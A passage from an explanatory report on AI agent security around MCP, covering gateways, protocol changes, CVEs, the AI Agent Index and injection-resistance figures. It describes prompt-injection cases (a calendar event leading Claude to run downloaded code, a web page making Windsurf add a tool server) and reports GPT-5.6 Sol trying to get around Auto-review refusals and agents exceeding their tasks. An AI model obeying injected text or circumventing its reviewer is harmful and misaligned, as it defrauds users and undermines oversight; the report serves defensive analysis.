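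### Keeping credentials away from the agent

If the assistant can read D's access token, a script can use the token to pay directly, or an injected instruction can make the assistant send it to an attacker. Even a settings file on the employee's computer is a poor place to keep the token. In February 2026 the Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that reports flaws to vendors, disclosed that Docker Desktop had stored credentials for MCP servers as plain text. Any low-privileged program on the machine could have exposed them. Docker replied that the problem affected a beta version and would not receive a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known flaw.

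With a gateway, E can keep D's token out of the assistant's reach. The assistant receives a separate credential that is valid only at the gateway, so anyone who steals it still has to get past the gateway's rules. E can also replace or cancel D's token in one place.

MCP's security guidance supports this separation. It forbids tool servers from accepting tokens that were not issued for them and from forwarding such tokens to other services ("token passthrough"). Without these rules, a stolen token could work in several places, and D's log could attribute a call to the wrong program. A gateway that acts as a tool server therefore needs one credential from the assistant and a different one for D.

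The guidance also recommends narrow tokens. The assistant would start with permission for low-risk operations such as reading, and D's server would require further permission when the assistant first tried to pay. A token that covers everything from the start means fewer prompts for the employee, but anyone who steals it gets every permission.

The July revision tightened these rules. A client that connects to many tools also deals with many authorization servers, the services that issue tokens. A hostile server can try a "mix-up" attack, tricking the client into handing over a login code from an honest server. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must now store credentials under the issuer's name and never use them with another issuer. They must also check the issuer's name, if the response includes it, before redeeming a login code. The protection fails if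 the honest server omits its name, which the specification still permits.

### What the July 2026 revision changed

Before 28 July 2026, a client opened a session with a remote tool server by exchanging setup messages. The server could then issue a session number, which the client had to include in every later request. A large vendor runs many copies of its server, so it had to either route each client back to the same copy or store session data where all the copies could reach it.

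The revision removed the greetings and the session number. Every request now carries its own protocol version and a list of what the client supports, so any copy of the server can answer it. In their announcement, the Model Context Protocol maintainers call this one of the changes developers had requested most. The specification also forbids servers from treating an open connection, or even a running local process, as evidence that two requests belong to the same conversation.

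A gateway therefore cannot check the agent once at the start of a session and trust what follows. Kale concludes that it has to inspect every call, and Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered verdicts supports that conclusion. Some rules still require the gateway to remember earlier calls. E's policy limits the day's payments to 10,000 euros, so the gateway has to keep a running total. If E runs several copies of the gateway, they have to share that total, or each copy could approve 10,000 euros.

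#### Handles

A server can still remember things between calls, but it has to do so explicitly. It creates an identifier, called a handle, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) proposed this method, and the revision adopted it. The maintainers' post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gives the example of a shopping basket, where one tool creates the basket and returns a `basket_id`, and another uses that ID to add an item. The maintainers prefer handles to hidden session data because the model can reason about a handle and use it with several tools.

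Handles can make a gateway's job harder. Suppose D splits payments into two tools:

| Call | Arguments | What the gateway can check |
|---|---|---|
| `prepare_payment` | The fraudster's account; 4,800 euros | Account and amount |
| `release_payment` | `draft_71` | Only the handle |

A gateway could not apply E's rule about new accounts to the second call by checking only that call's arguments. It would have to apply the rule when the assistant prepares the payment, or store the contents of `draft_71`. Even then, someone could change the draft through D's website before the assistant releases it. D could avoid the problem by requiring the account and the amount in both calls.

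Under MCP's guidance, servers must not treat possession of a handle as proof of identity. Kale's warning that an attacker who reads a handle, or plants one through a prompt injection, has "a valid credential" is therefore true only of a server that breaks this rule. Servers should also make handles hard to guess and store each one under the user's verified identity, so that D would reject E's `draft_71` from anyone else. These measures don't protect E if the fraudster's email persuades E's own assistant to release the wrong draft, because the handle belongs to E and D's check succeeds.

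#### Headers that a gateway can read

An MCP request over the web has a body, which contains the tool call, and a few short headers. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced new headers, network equipment previously had to decrypt each request and parse the whole body to find out which tool it named. Clients must now copy the request type and tool name into headers, so a gateway can sort and count calls without parsing their bodies, though it still has to decrypt the connection.

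A tool vendor can also have selected arguments copied into headers. D could mark the account number in its tool's schema, and every client that follows the specification would then send it in a header such as `Mcp-Param-Account`. D could mark the amount too, but would have to express it in cents, because only text, whole numbers and true-or-false values can be copied. E's gateway could then check both headers against its rules.

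The copy creates a new risk, because a malicious client could put the printer's account in the header and the fraudster's in the body. The gateway would then approve a payment to the printer, but D's server would pay the fraudster. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires any server that processes the body to compare it with the headers and reject the request if they don't match. A gateway that reads only the headers relies on D's server to make this check. Older versions of the protocol don't require it, so the specification recommends that gateways that apply rules to headers reject requests using those versions.

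Even matching headers give the gateway little information. Tigera's *The New MCP Headers Are a Gift to Gateways* notes that they don't identify the caller or record whether the call is allowed. Tigera sells gateways, but the specification supports this point. In a blog article quoted by Nordic APIs, Posta distinguishes directing traffic from authorising it: "The mistake is extrapolating from routing to policy and trust." E could use the headers to separate payments from harmless searches, then have the gateway read each payment's full body and verify who sent it.

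#### Confirmations and logs

The revision also changed how a tool requests confirmation. D's server used to send its question over a connection that the client kept open. It now returns the question as an interim result, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. A server may send a question only while handling a request, so the employee never gets a prompt unless the assistant has made a request.

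A gateway can record both the question and the answer, but A's program supplies the answer, so neither the gateway nor D can determine from the message alone whether a person gave it. A confirmation in D's own phone app would still be stronger evidence.

A smaller change in the revision helps investigators more. It documents standard names for trace identifiers, so E can match the entries for one tool call in the logs of A's program, the gateway and D's server. Several products already did this, but the specification had no agreed names.

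Old and new traffic will coexist for some time. Anthropic said on the day of the release that it was still rolling out support across its Claude products, and the maintainers promise at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. A gateway that rejects older requests could therefore cut off agents that still work normally.

### When the gateway is the target

A gateway that holds credentials for many tools is an attractive target, and a flaw in it can expose everything behind it. Two widely reported flaws in 2026 show different ways this can happen.

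LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that connects programs to many model providers and can also route MCP calls. Before version 1.84.0 it had a flaw in how it checked callers, listed as CVE-2026-59822. From the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), the attack can be reconstructed:

1. An attacker without an account sends a request with an invented value in the header that normally contains a key.
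2. LiteLLM checks the value as one of its own keys, and the check fails.
3. The software falls back to a route intended for another kind of login token and replaces the failed result with an empty identity.
4. The request continues to the tools behind the gateway.

Corgea, a security company, traces the fault to code that tried to support two meanings of the same header. LiteLLM let the caller in even though it found no valid key. This design broke a principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, under which software refuses access unless it finds a reason to allow it.

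*CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists severity scores of 8.2 and 8.8 out of 10 for the flaw under two versions of the standard scale. On 9 July, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no known exploitation but noted that attackers could automate the attack. On 2 September, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, according to Corgea and Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026). Organisations that had not updated by then had been exposed for almost two months after the record's publication.

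LiteLLM had appeared in that catalogue before. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* describes an earlier flaw that let attackers inject commands. LiteLLM also manages keys, tracks costs and distributes traffic among models. These functions are useful, but each adds code to a component that Anderson would have wanted small enough to test exhaustively.

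Docker MCP Gateway failed at a different point, when it started tool servers. It runs them in containers, which are isolated packages that hold a program and the files it needs. This should keep a hostile server away from the rest of the computer. But the gateway built the command that started each container using text from a descriptive label on the container's image. An attacker could write a label that added options to the command. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-55887* (2026), these options could give the container access to the computer's entire file system and run its program with full administrative rights.

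The attack worked only if the victim referred to the attacker's image or used a catalogue that included it. Jabr Al-Otaibi, a researcher, found the flaw. The Zero Day Initiative reported it to Docker on 20 May 2026 and published its advisory, *Docker MCP Plugin OCI Image Label Parsing Argument Injection Remote Code Execution* (2026), on 24 June. Eventus Security's *Docker MCP Gateway Vulnerability Bypasses Container Isolation* lists the affected versions as 0.21.0 up to, but not including, 0.42.2.

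The Docker flaw resembles a prompt injection, since text meant only to describe a tool took effect as an instruction. But the fault was in ordinary code, so Docker could fix it properly. According to Docker's advisory, reproduced by the French research network's security team, CERT-RENATER, the gateway now takes only descriptive fields from the label and ignores any that control how the container runs.

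A gateway's security also depends on how an organisation runs it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-64443* (2025) describes an earlier flaw in Docker's gateway that let a malicious website or advertisement reach the tools behind it through the victim's browser. The attack worked only when the gateway accepted network connections, which it does not do in its default local mode. E would need a network mode to serve a whole office from one gateway, and would have to secure it against such attacks.

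E can limit its losses by restricting what the gateway can do at D. If D enforces the 10,000 euro daily limit on the gateway's token and requires approval in its phone app for new payees, an attacker who takes over the gateway still can't empty the account or pay a new payee without approval.

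## How many agent products have a boundary, and why others lack one

Before buying the assistant, employer E would want to know which of these protections company A has built into it. For many products, E could not find this out from public documents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agent products had published by 31 December 2025. It found a documented sandbox or virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps the agent away from the real one) for only nine.

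### What the AI Agent Index counted

Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidates. They kept products that could pursue a broad goal, make at least three tool calls without help and change things outside the conversation. A product also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suited to general work, which ruled out agents that only write code or analyse legal documents. Finally, it needed a large audience or a prominent developer, such as a company worth at least a billion dollars. This left 12 chat products, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise products, which businesses use to automate office work.

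Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product from documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and a second person checked every entry. They did not test how any agent behaved. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The main counts for tools and safeguards were:

| Finding in public documents | Products |
|---|---|
| Support for MCP | 20 of 30 |
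| Sandbox or virtual machine | 9 of 30 |
| Limits on what tools may do | 8 of 30 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 of 30 |
| No guardrails found | 9 of 30 |
| Optional guardrails, but no containment found | 7 of 13 enterprise products |

The groups overlap, so the rows do not add up to 30. Only nine products document a sandbox, so at least 11 of the 20 that support MCP do not document one.

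A company might filter every tool result without saying so publicly, so missing documentation does not prove that a product lacks a safeguard. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information and "none" only where they confirmed that a feature was absent. Readers could also overestimate a product's protection, because a documented defence may be weak and nobody tested it for the Index.

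The categories also differ from the mediation layers E needs. A "defence against prompt injection" could be extra training for the model, and a limit on permissions could be a list of allowed tools, which would let the fraudulent payment through. It is therefore unclear from the counts how many products would check an account number before paying.

Enterprise products, the kind E would probably buy, had the largest gaps in their safety documentation. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each product and found nothing in 66% of the enterprise entries, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the only product with information of all eight kinds.

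The products varied in how they restricted their agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent worked on a hosted virtual computer with limited network access and asked the user before completing a purchase. Perplexity's browser, Comet, carried on by itself once it had started a task. Staufer and colleagues found no containment for Comet beyond measures against prompt injection, and security researchers had reported several injection flaws in it during 2025.

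HubSpot's Breeze, an enterprise product, had a partial boundary. It required approval for actions by default, but agents that started automatically, for example when a customer record changed, could act without approval. Its tools mostly reached the customer's own databases, which limited the harm an agent could do elsewhere. Its documents described no sandbox.

### What had changed by late 2026

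OpenAI's main agents now have several layers of protection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), first published in September, describes how they work in Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex has a sandbox, and a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside it. Auto-review blocks any command it classifies as unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use in its products for signs of misbehaviour, which it says comes at "significant compute cost."

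By default, the agent also receives a confirmation policy, which lists actions that need the user's approval, such as purchases. The policy is an instruction to the model, so it depends on the model following it. OpenAI measured its effect in simulated workplaces with ambiguous requests, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. These are the percentages of unintended outcomes:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
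|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data disclosed | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The policy helped the older model a great deal. Astra made far fewer mistakes even without the policy, which mainly reduced its unauthorised transactions. OpenAI made these tests deliberately hard, so error rates in normal use should be lower. A payment tool would still benefit from a limit enforced by ordinary code.

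How well a layer works also depends on its configuration. In another test, OpenAI recorded what agents did right after Auto-review refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of Auto-review. Astra made no such attempts.

In late September OpenAI added "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, so a mistake there doesn't have to affect the files on an employee's machine. But dots also work through connected tools, including email, and a separate computer doesn't protect against mistakes made through those tools.

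OpenAI's leading agents therefore now ship with a boundary, and there were always some agent products with one. Anthropic's browser extension also asks for approval by default, as the Manifold case showed. Organisations can add a gateway such as Docker's or LiteLLM's, but it protects only those that install it. One company's documents cannot show whether the shortage persists among the other products in the Index, particularly the enterprise ones.

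OpenAI's safeguards still leave a narrower gap. As OpenAI describes them, none uses fixed rules to check where the account number in a payment came from. Auto-review and the monitoring rely on models, and the sandbox restricts where code runs.

### What protection costs the developer

The strictest designs, such as CaMeL, make agents noticeably less useful, and an agent developer could reasonably decide that customers would not accept this. But SPILLWAY made agents only slightly less useful and added little delay, so neither problem can explain why a product would have no layer at all.

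Timing may partly explain why some products lack a boundary. SPILLWAY and ToolFence, which also reduces usefulness only slightly, both date from 2026, too late for the products in the Index. But sandboxes are much older than language models, and most of the 30 products had no documented sandbox.

The expense of running checks probably matters more to small developers. OpenAI accepts a significant cost to monitor its agents, but it owns the model. A developer that rents its model and pays for each token gets a bigger bill with every tool result that a second model reads. Rules written in ordinary code avoid this cost, though someone has to write them.

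OpenAI's experience with dots shows how much work it can take to write rules for agents, even when the rules are instructions to a model. The company wrote a new confirmation policy for dots and new instructions for Auto-review. Human testers then found weaknesses in how the agents disclosed sensitive information and asked for approval, so OpenAI revised the policy and repeated some of the tests.

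It also had to check that Auto-review would not block too much ordinary work, so it replayed 5,000 requests from its own employees' dots and measured how many Auto-review refused. It tested whether Auto-review caught bad actions by editing real sessions so that an action was no longer allowed, with 30 cases in each of six categories. Auto-review did slightly worse where it was unclear whether the user had authorised the action. Few developers have thousands of real sessions to test with before a launch.

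The main difficulty for E is that A cannot write the most useful rule alone. The code that compares an account with a supplier register is short and would work for any customer, but each customer must keep its own register accurate.

### Who can act, and who pays for the loss

Many developers respond to this difficulty by leaving safeguards to their customers, which is the best-documented explanation for the missing boundaries. According to Staufer and colleagues, companies that provide platforms for building agents, including Zapier and Salesforce, generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protection. OpenAI did the same with its AgentKit platform, although it built safeguards into ChatGPT Agent. Whether a product has built-in safeguards therefore seems to depend on the type of product as well as the company's attitude to safety.

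Developers have a good reason to leave some decisions to the customer. Staufer and colleagues point out that a platform cannot anticipate every use of its agents and the business using them cannot inspect the model, so "neither fully controls or has visibility into the other's contribution." But a developer can choose a safe default. A could refuse all payments to new accounts until E connects its supplier register or changes the setting, much as HubSpot requires approval unless the customer turns it off.

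Divided control also makes some checks hard to build. OpenAI supplies both the model and the surrounding software for ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. HubSpot runs Breeze on OpenAI's models, and its customers configure the agents. Staufer and colleagues add that in every case the developer has limited control over external tools. This helps explain why companies rarely pass provenance labels to one another. It doesn't explain a missing sandbox or spending limit, which the developer could add without anyone's help.

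Even basic cooperation between agents and websites was rare in 2025. Of the 30 products, only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify their source. Six products identified themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser. If company D cannot tell an agent from a person, it cannot set a lower payment limit for agents.

A may also have too little to gain from protecting E. Suppose a check costs A 50 euros a year per customer and prevents one fraud of 4,800 euros a year among every 50 customers. It saves an average of 96 euros per customer, so it is worth having. If A had to repay every loss, it would install the check. If A had to repay only a quarter, it would save 24 euros per customer and lose 26 euros overall on each one.

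Customers could solve this by paying more for a safer assistant if they knew which ones were safer, but the empty fields in the Index suggest that they often can't find out. Staufer and colleagues warn that responsibility is so spread out that no single party clearly bears it. They did not measure whether this makes developers spend less on safeguards, so the explanation is plausible but untested.

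The evidence on commercial haste is mixed. Of the 30 products, 24 were new or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. Developers published capability scores for nine products but agent-specific safety reports for only four. This is consistent with companies launching first and adding safeguards later. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were competing as hard as anyone, published some of the most thorough safety information. They also have more staff to write it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much protection smaller companies had built.

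### Whether a better model could replace the layer

A developer might also skip the layer because they believe models will soon resist attacks by themselves. Models have improved at this. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) is OpenAI's 7 October safety update on the two models behind most ChatGPT accounts. According to 鲍's article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, Sol scored 97.13% and Luna 95.80% for resisting indirect prompt injection in OpenAI's system card. The larger Astra scored 99.79% in September.

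These tests are demanding because the attacks come from GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to break other models. In an earlier comparison on the older GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human attackers in 13%. A typical fraudster would probably do worse than GPT-Red, although fraudsters can use AI too.

Progress has been clearer for some models than for others. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that indirect attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 2.94% of the time. The October score for its successor, GPT-6 Luna, implies a success rate of 4.20%. The attacks may have changed between the two tests, so the increase doesn't prove that the new model is weaker.

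#### From one attempt to many

A score of 97.13% sounds high, but an attacker can send more than one email. Let r be the share of attempts that the model resists. If each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P(n) = 1 − rⁿ.

For Sol, ten attempts give 1 − 0.9713¹⁰, or about 25%. The same calculation for all three models gives these chances of at least one success:

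| Attempts | GPT-6 Luna (r = 0.9580) | GPT-6 Sol (r = 0.9713) | GPT-6 Astra (r = 0.9979) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 25 | 66% | 52% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 95% | 19% |

An attacker would need 24 attempts for an even chance of success against Sol and 330 against Astra. Since an email costs almost nothing to send, a determined fraudster would be willing to make either number of attempts.

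The independence assumption can make the risk look too high. If the fraudster sends the same email 25 times, a model that refuses it once will probably keep refusing. The assumption can also overstate the risk when a model is weaker in some situations than in others. Suppose Sol could never be fooled in half of all situations and failed 5.74% of the time in the other half. Its average failure rate would still be 2.87%, but the chance that at least one of 25 attacks in the same situation succeeds would be 39%, rather than the 52% that independence implies.

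Figures for Claude Opus 4.6 fit this pattern. SuperAlign, summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that single attacks on an agent operating a computer desktop succeeded about 18% of the time without extra safeguards. When attackers had 200 attempts, the success rate rose to nearly 80%. It would have been almost 100% if the attempts were independent, which suggests that every attempt failed in some situations. With safeguards switched on, the success rate over 200 attempts was still above 50%.

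The assumption can also make the risk look too low, because attackers learn. A fraudster who gets a reply from the assistant can see what it objected to and rewrite the next email, so the tenth attempt may be much stronger than the first. The adaptive attacks of Nasr and colleagues worked this way against published defences. One success can also lead to others. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) describes simulated tests in which OpenAI's red team found injected texts that made an agent copy them into its own emails, files and Slack posts, where other agents could read them.

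An outside test of two OpenAI models shows how unreliable the simple formula is. The security company Gray Swan ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts:

| Model | Predicted from OpenAI's single-attempt score | Gray Swan's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3% | 8.5% |

The formula predicts too much risk for one model and too little for the other. The two companies used different attacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence. The comparison does show that E could not calculate its own risk from one test's score.

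#### Tests in which no attack succeeded

OpenAI's recent tests of dots had much more encouraging results. The first used 100 simulated inboxes, each with 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks meant to make the agent reveal private information, forward mail or divert a payment. The attacking model had details of the confirmation policy and the available tools, but none of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In a second test, the attacker refined its emails based on the agent's responses, and all 2,638 attempts failed.

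The strength of this evidence again depends on whether the trials were independent. If each email counts as a separate trial, the attack success rate is below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the emails in each inbox all went to the same running agent. If only the 100 inboxes count as separate trials, the chance that an inbox contains a successful attack could be as high as 3%.

OpenAI's human testers found ways to attack dots. The attacks usually required a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques across several services. They were also often hard to reproduce. OpenAI judged the remaining risk acceptable for a launch.

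Willison describes a public challenge with a similar outcome, in which people made 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, and none succeeded. He concludes that AI labs' training seems to make such attacks much harder, but he still advises against using an agent in production where a prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

#### Failures that injection scores leave out

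A resistance score also covers only some of the ways an agent can go wrong. The unauthorised transactions in OpenAI's workplace tests arose from confusing tasks and permissions, and they still occurred at a rate of 4.3% with Astra and the confirmation policy. In long sessions, where OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks with changing permissions, the agents also exceeded their task in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and last, and in 19.7% with ten. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information from one task to another, as moderate and found no severe ones.

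False information is a separate problem from injected commands. Choi and colleagues found that forged data often fooled a model that resisted nearly all of their injected commands. Newer models may be better at noticing forged data, but high resistance to commands does not prove that they are.

The software around the model can fail as well. Cross cites two flaws that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. An injection could make the framework run unauthorised code because of how it connected the model's output to tools. A better model would make the first step of such an attack harder, but only fixing the framework would remove the flaws.

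One successful fraudulent email could also lead to losses at many businesses, because nearly all the products in the Index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A fraudster who found wording that worked on one assistant could send it to thousands of businesses whose assistants run on the same model. Many of them could lose money on the same day, even though each one's risk in an average month might be low. Each business's own payment rules would limit the damage.

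OpenAI has kept adding layers as its models improve. It calls alignment, the training that shapes a model's behaviour, its "primary lever" against misbehaviour, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also lists sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. With a better model, A could reasonably interrupt the employee less often over harmless actions, but it should still check new accounts, because E may never recover a payment once it has reached the fraudster.

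## Security reports in which companies disagreed about who must fix the flaw

If E lost 4,800 euros to the fraudulent invoice, each supplier could truthfully reply that its own product had worked as designed. C's tool delivered the mail, D's tool made an authorised payment, and A's assistant used two tools that E had connected. Security researchers have received similar replies about real products. Three reports published between May 2025 and April 2026 show what the companies disagreed about and what they changed.

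### A calendar entry that ran code

Claude Desktop Extensions are local tool servers that Anthropic distributes through its marketplace. A user installs one with a single click, and it runs outside any sandbox with all the user's permissions. LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, from February 2026, describes an attack on a user who has connected both Google Calendar and Desktop Commander, a tool that runs commands on the computer.

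LayerX created a calendar event called "Task Management" containing instructions to download and run some code. The user then asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", and Claude downloaded and ran the code. Anyone who could add an event to the user's calendar could have chosen that code. LayerX rated the flaw 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale and estimated that it affected more than 10,000 users and 50 extensions.

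LayerX reported the flaw to Anthropic, which declined to change the product. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* quotes the company's reply that the flaw "falls outside our current threat model", meaning the attacks it undertakes to defend against. Anthropic described the feature as a local development tool whose users decide which servers to run and what those servers may do. A spokesperson added that the victim must have installed the tools on purpose and "granted permission to run them without prompts."

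LayerX had written that the attack needed no confirmation prompt. Both accounts can be true if the user had already turned the prompts off, so the dispute is about what that user had agreed to.

Anthropic's reply is convincing about installation, since someone who installs a program that runs commands should expect it to run commands. It is less convincing about the combination of tools. The user had approved a calendar and a command tool, and Claude used the command tool to act on text from the calendar. Anthropic's program handled both the calendar event and the command, but the calendar connector only returned the event and Desktop Commander only received the command, so neither vendor could have noticed anything wrong.

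LayerX argues that calendar data should never reach a tool that runs commands unless the user has explicitly agreed at least once. This is hard to do in practice. Under a rule like that of FIDES, which treats everything a model writes after reading untrusted text as untrusted, Claude Desktop would have to ask before every command for the rest of the session once it had read the calendar. Programmers who had turned the prompts off would dislike that, but they would see any command a stranger had suggested before it ran.

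Anthropic had changed nothing when LayerX published its report. Roy Paz, LayerX's principal security researcher, called for a "shared responsibility" model that settles which company secures each layer of an AI tool.

### Software kits that start any program

The maintainers of MCP publish official software kits, which developers build into their products. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies how a client starts a tool server as a process on the same machine. The kit starts whatever program the configuration names. If that program is not a tool server, the kit reports an error only after the program has run.

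This is harmless while people write their own configurations. OX Security, a company that sells software-security products, looked for products in which somebody else could write them. It published its findings on 15 April 2026. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes several ways in:

- LangFlow, a tool for building agents, let visitors to a publicly reachable copy enter a configuration without logging in.
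- Letta AI offered only remote tool servers on its website, but its own server also accepted requests to start a local one.
- In the coding tool Windsurf, text from a hostile web page could make the agent add a tool server to its own configuration file, and the program then started it without a click.

OX ran commands on six live platforms. It also submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP registries, and nine accepted it.

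OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, although OX counted just over 7,000 servers on the public internet. The figure of more than 150 million downloads is a poor measure of danger, because one organisation may download a kit many times, and a product that uses the kit is at risk only if an outsider can influence the configuration.

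#### What Anthropic and the others answered

OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post by the developer of a rival gateway, quotes a written answer in which Anthropic calls the behaviour an explicit part of how local servers work. Anthropic adds, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default."

The word "expected", which Tom's Hardware and others repeated, comes from OX's account of the exchange, as does the claim that Anthropic considers it the developer's job to clean up inputs. OX also says that Anthropic did not object to publication. According to flyingpenguin, Anthropic later changed a security document to advise caution with adapters that start local servers, but did not change the code.

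Other suppliers took the same view. LangChain, whose framework passes configurations to MCP's kit, replied that application developers must check input from untrusted sources. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 13 projects that treated the behaviour as intended, including some from Amazon, Google and NVIDIA. Some replied that their product exists to run code, and others that they only supply a connecting layer. Still others relied on a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but points out that an intruder could still use the free computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

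#### Repairs in the products built on the kits

OX's summary lists ten products with CVE numbers. Three had a patch, one had added a warning, and the other six had only received OX's report.

LiteLLM, the gateway discussed above, was one of the three. Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) explain in *Security Update* that anyone with a valid key and permission to create tool servers could run commands on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM now accepts only seven named programs and lets only administrators use its functions for testing a new server. The second restriction is probably stronger, because the permitted programs include Python and Docker, which can run almost anything.

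LangFlow took longer. OX reported the flaw on 11 January and received its first direct acknowledgement on 18 March. On 2 July, IBM, which owns LangFlow, issued a fix for a flaw in which part of the software started programs from a configuration without repeating the safety checks (IBM, 2026). OX may not have found this one. IBM's *Security Bulletin* on LangFlow's MCP features describes more weaknesses in how LangFlow checked commands. IBM evidently needed several attempts to get these checks right, and each project that builds on the kit has to do so separately.

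#### The case for leaving the kits alone

Another security company, Obsidian Security, made the strongest reply to OX. Its *1-Click RCE in Flowise (CVE-2026-40933)* argues that this kind of connection is meant to start a chosen local program. Many tools need the user's files, browser or code, and a local process is the simplest way to give them access. The kit receives a command but no information about who wrote it. The same command may come from a programmer at their own desk or from a stranger filling in a web form, and only the application can distinguish the two.

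Obsidian proposes treating the feature as a vulnerability when a less trusted person or file can influence which program a more trusted system starts, unless the system checks that person's authority, isolates the program or obtains explicit approval. On a private computer, the user is therefore responsible, as with any installed program. For coding agents, Obsidian divides responsibility between the vendor, who must make the risk clear, and the user, who must understand what an approval permits. Obsidian is most concerned about platforms that many people share.

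Cursor, a coding tool, seems to have divided responsibility in a similar way. It rejected OX's report because the user must accept any change to the configuration file. But Cantina, which also sells security services, describes a related flaw in which an injected instruction could make the agent add a new tool server to the configuration. Cursor fixed this flaw by stopping the agent from writing to such files without approval.

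Both sides cite Flowise, an open-source platform for building agents. Flowise had done what Anthropic expects of developers by accepting only programs on a short list, but OX got around the list because a permitted program could start a forbidden one. OX concludes that separate checks in each product are not enough. It also suggests putting a list of allowed commands in the official kits, but that list could fail in the same way.

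Flowise blocked more options after OX and Obsidian reported ways past the list. It told Obsidian that it wanted to "limit what we know is bad without completely disabling features". Obsidian then found that an attacker could still take over a server by persuading a user to import a shared workflow. Obsidian recommends sandboxing local tool servers, limiting them to approved packages, or letting only administrators add them. Flowise's hosted service disables local tool servers.

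This reply does not refute OX's most modest proposal, which is that the kit should refuse a command unless the developer has either fixed the list of choices in advance or turned on a setting marked as dangerous. The setting would not make any command safe, and a hurried developer might turn it on without thinking. But it would take little effort, and every developer would learn that the function can run arbitrary programs. Obsidian is right that the kit has no bug in the ordinary sense, but the kit's default could still be improved. Obsidian itself advises developers to keep the feature off by default where they can.

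#### What MCP asks of developers now

OX describes MCP as a protocol that Anthropic created and maintains, but Anthropic gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, a few weeks before OX's first message. Decisions about changing the protocol or its official kits therefore now involve the project's maintainers as well as Anthropic.

They have been open about the risk. Cantina quotes their meeting notes of 31 March 2026, two weeks before OX published: "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution." (Stdio is the connection to a local server.) The July specification still doesn't limit which programs a client may start. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the kit's local connection "is not a sandbox" and doesn't protect the client and server from each other. Anyone who runs local servers with reduced rights has to enforce that separation themselves.

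The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has one firm rule on starting local servers, which is that a client offering one-click installation must show the user the complete command, warn that it is dangerous and wait for approval. The proposal behind this rule warned that clients could otherwise run hidden commands, and that people get used to approving anything labelled as an MCP server.

The rule suits Claude Desktop better than LangFlow. A consent box protects the owner of the computer that will run the command. On a shared platform, the person who sees the box may be the attacker, who will approve the command. A sandbox or an extra check on the person's authority would help there. Model Context Protocol guidance recommends both for services that start local servers on behalf of clients, but requires neither.

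Akamai says the protocol's July revision removed several older weaknesses, including session hijacking. But SecurityWeek, reporting on Akamai's analysis, writes that the people who build tool servers and run platforms now have to make security decisions that the protocol used to enforce.

### A public comment that exposed private files

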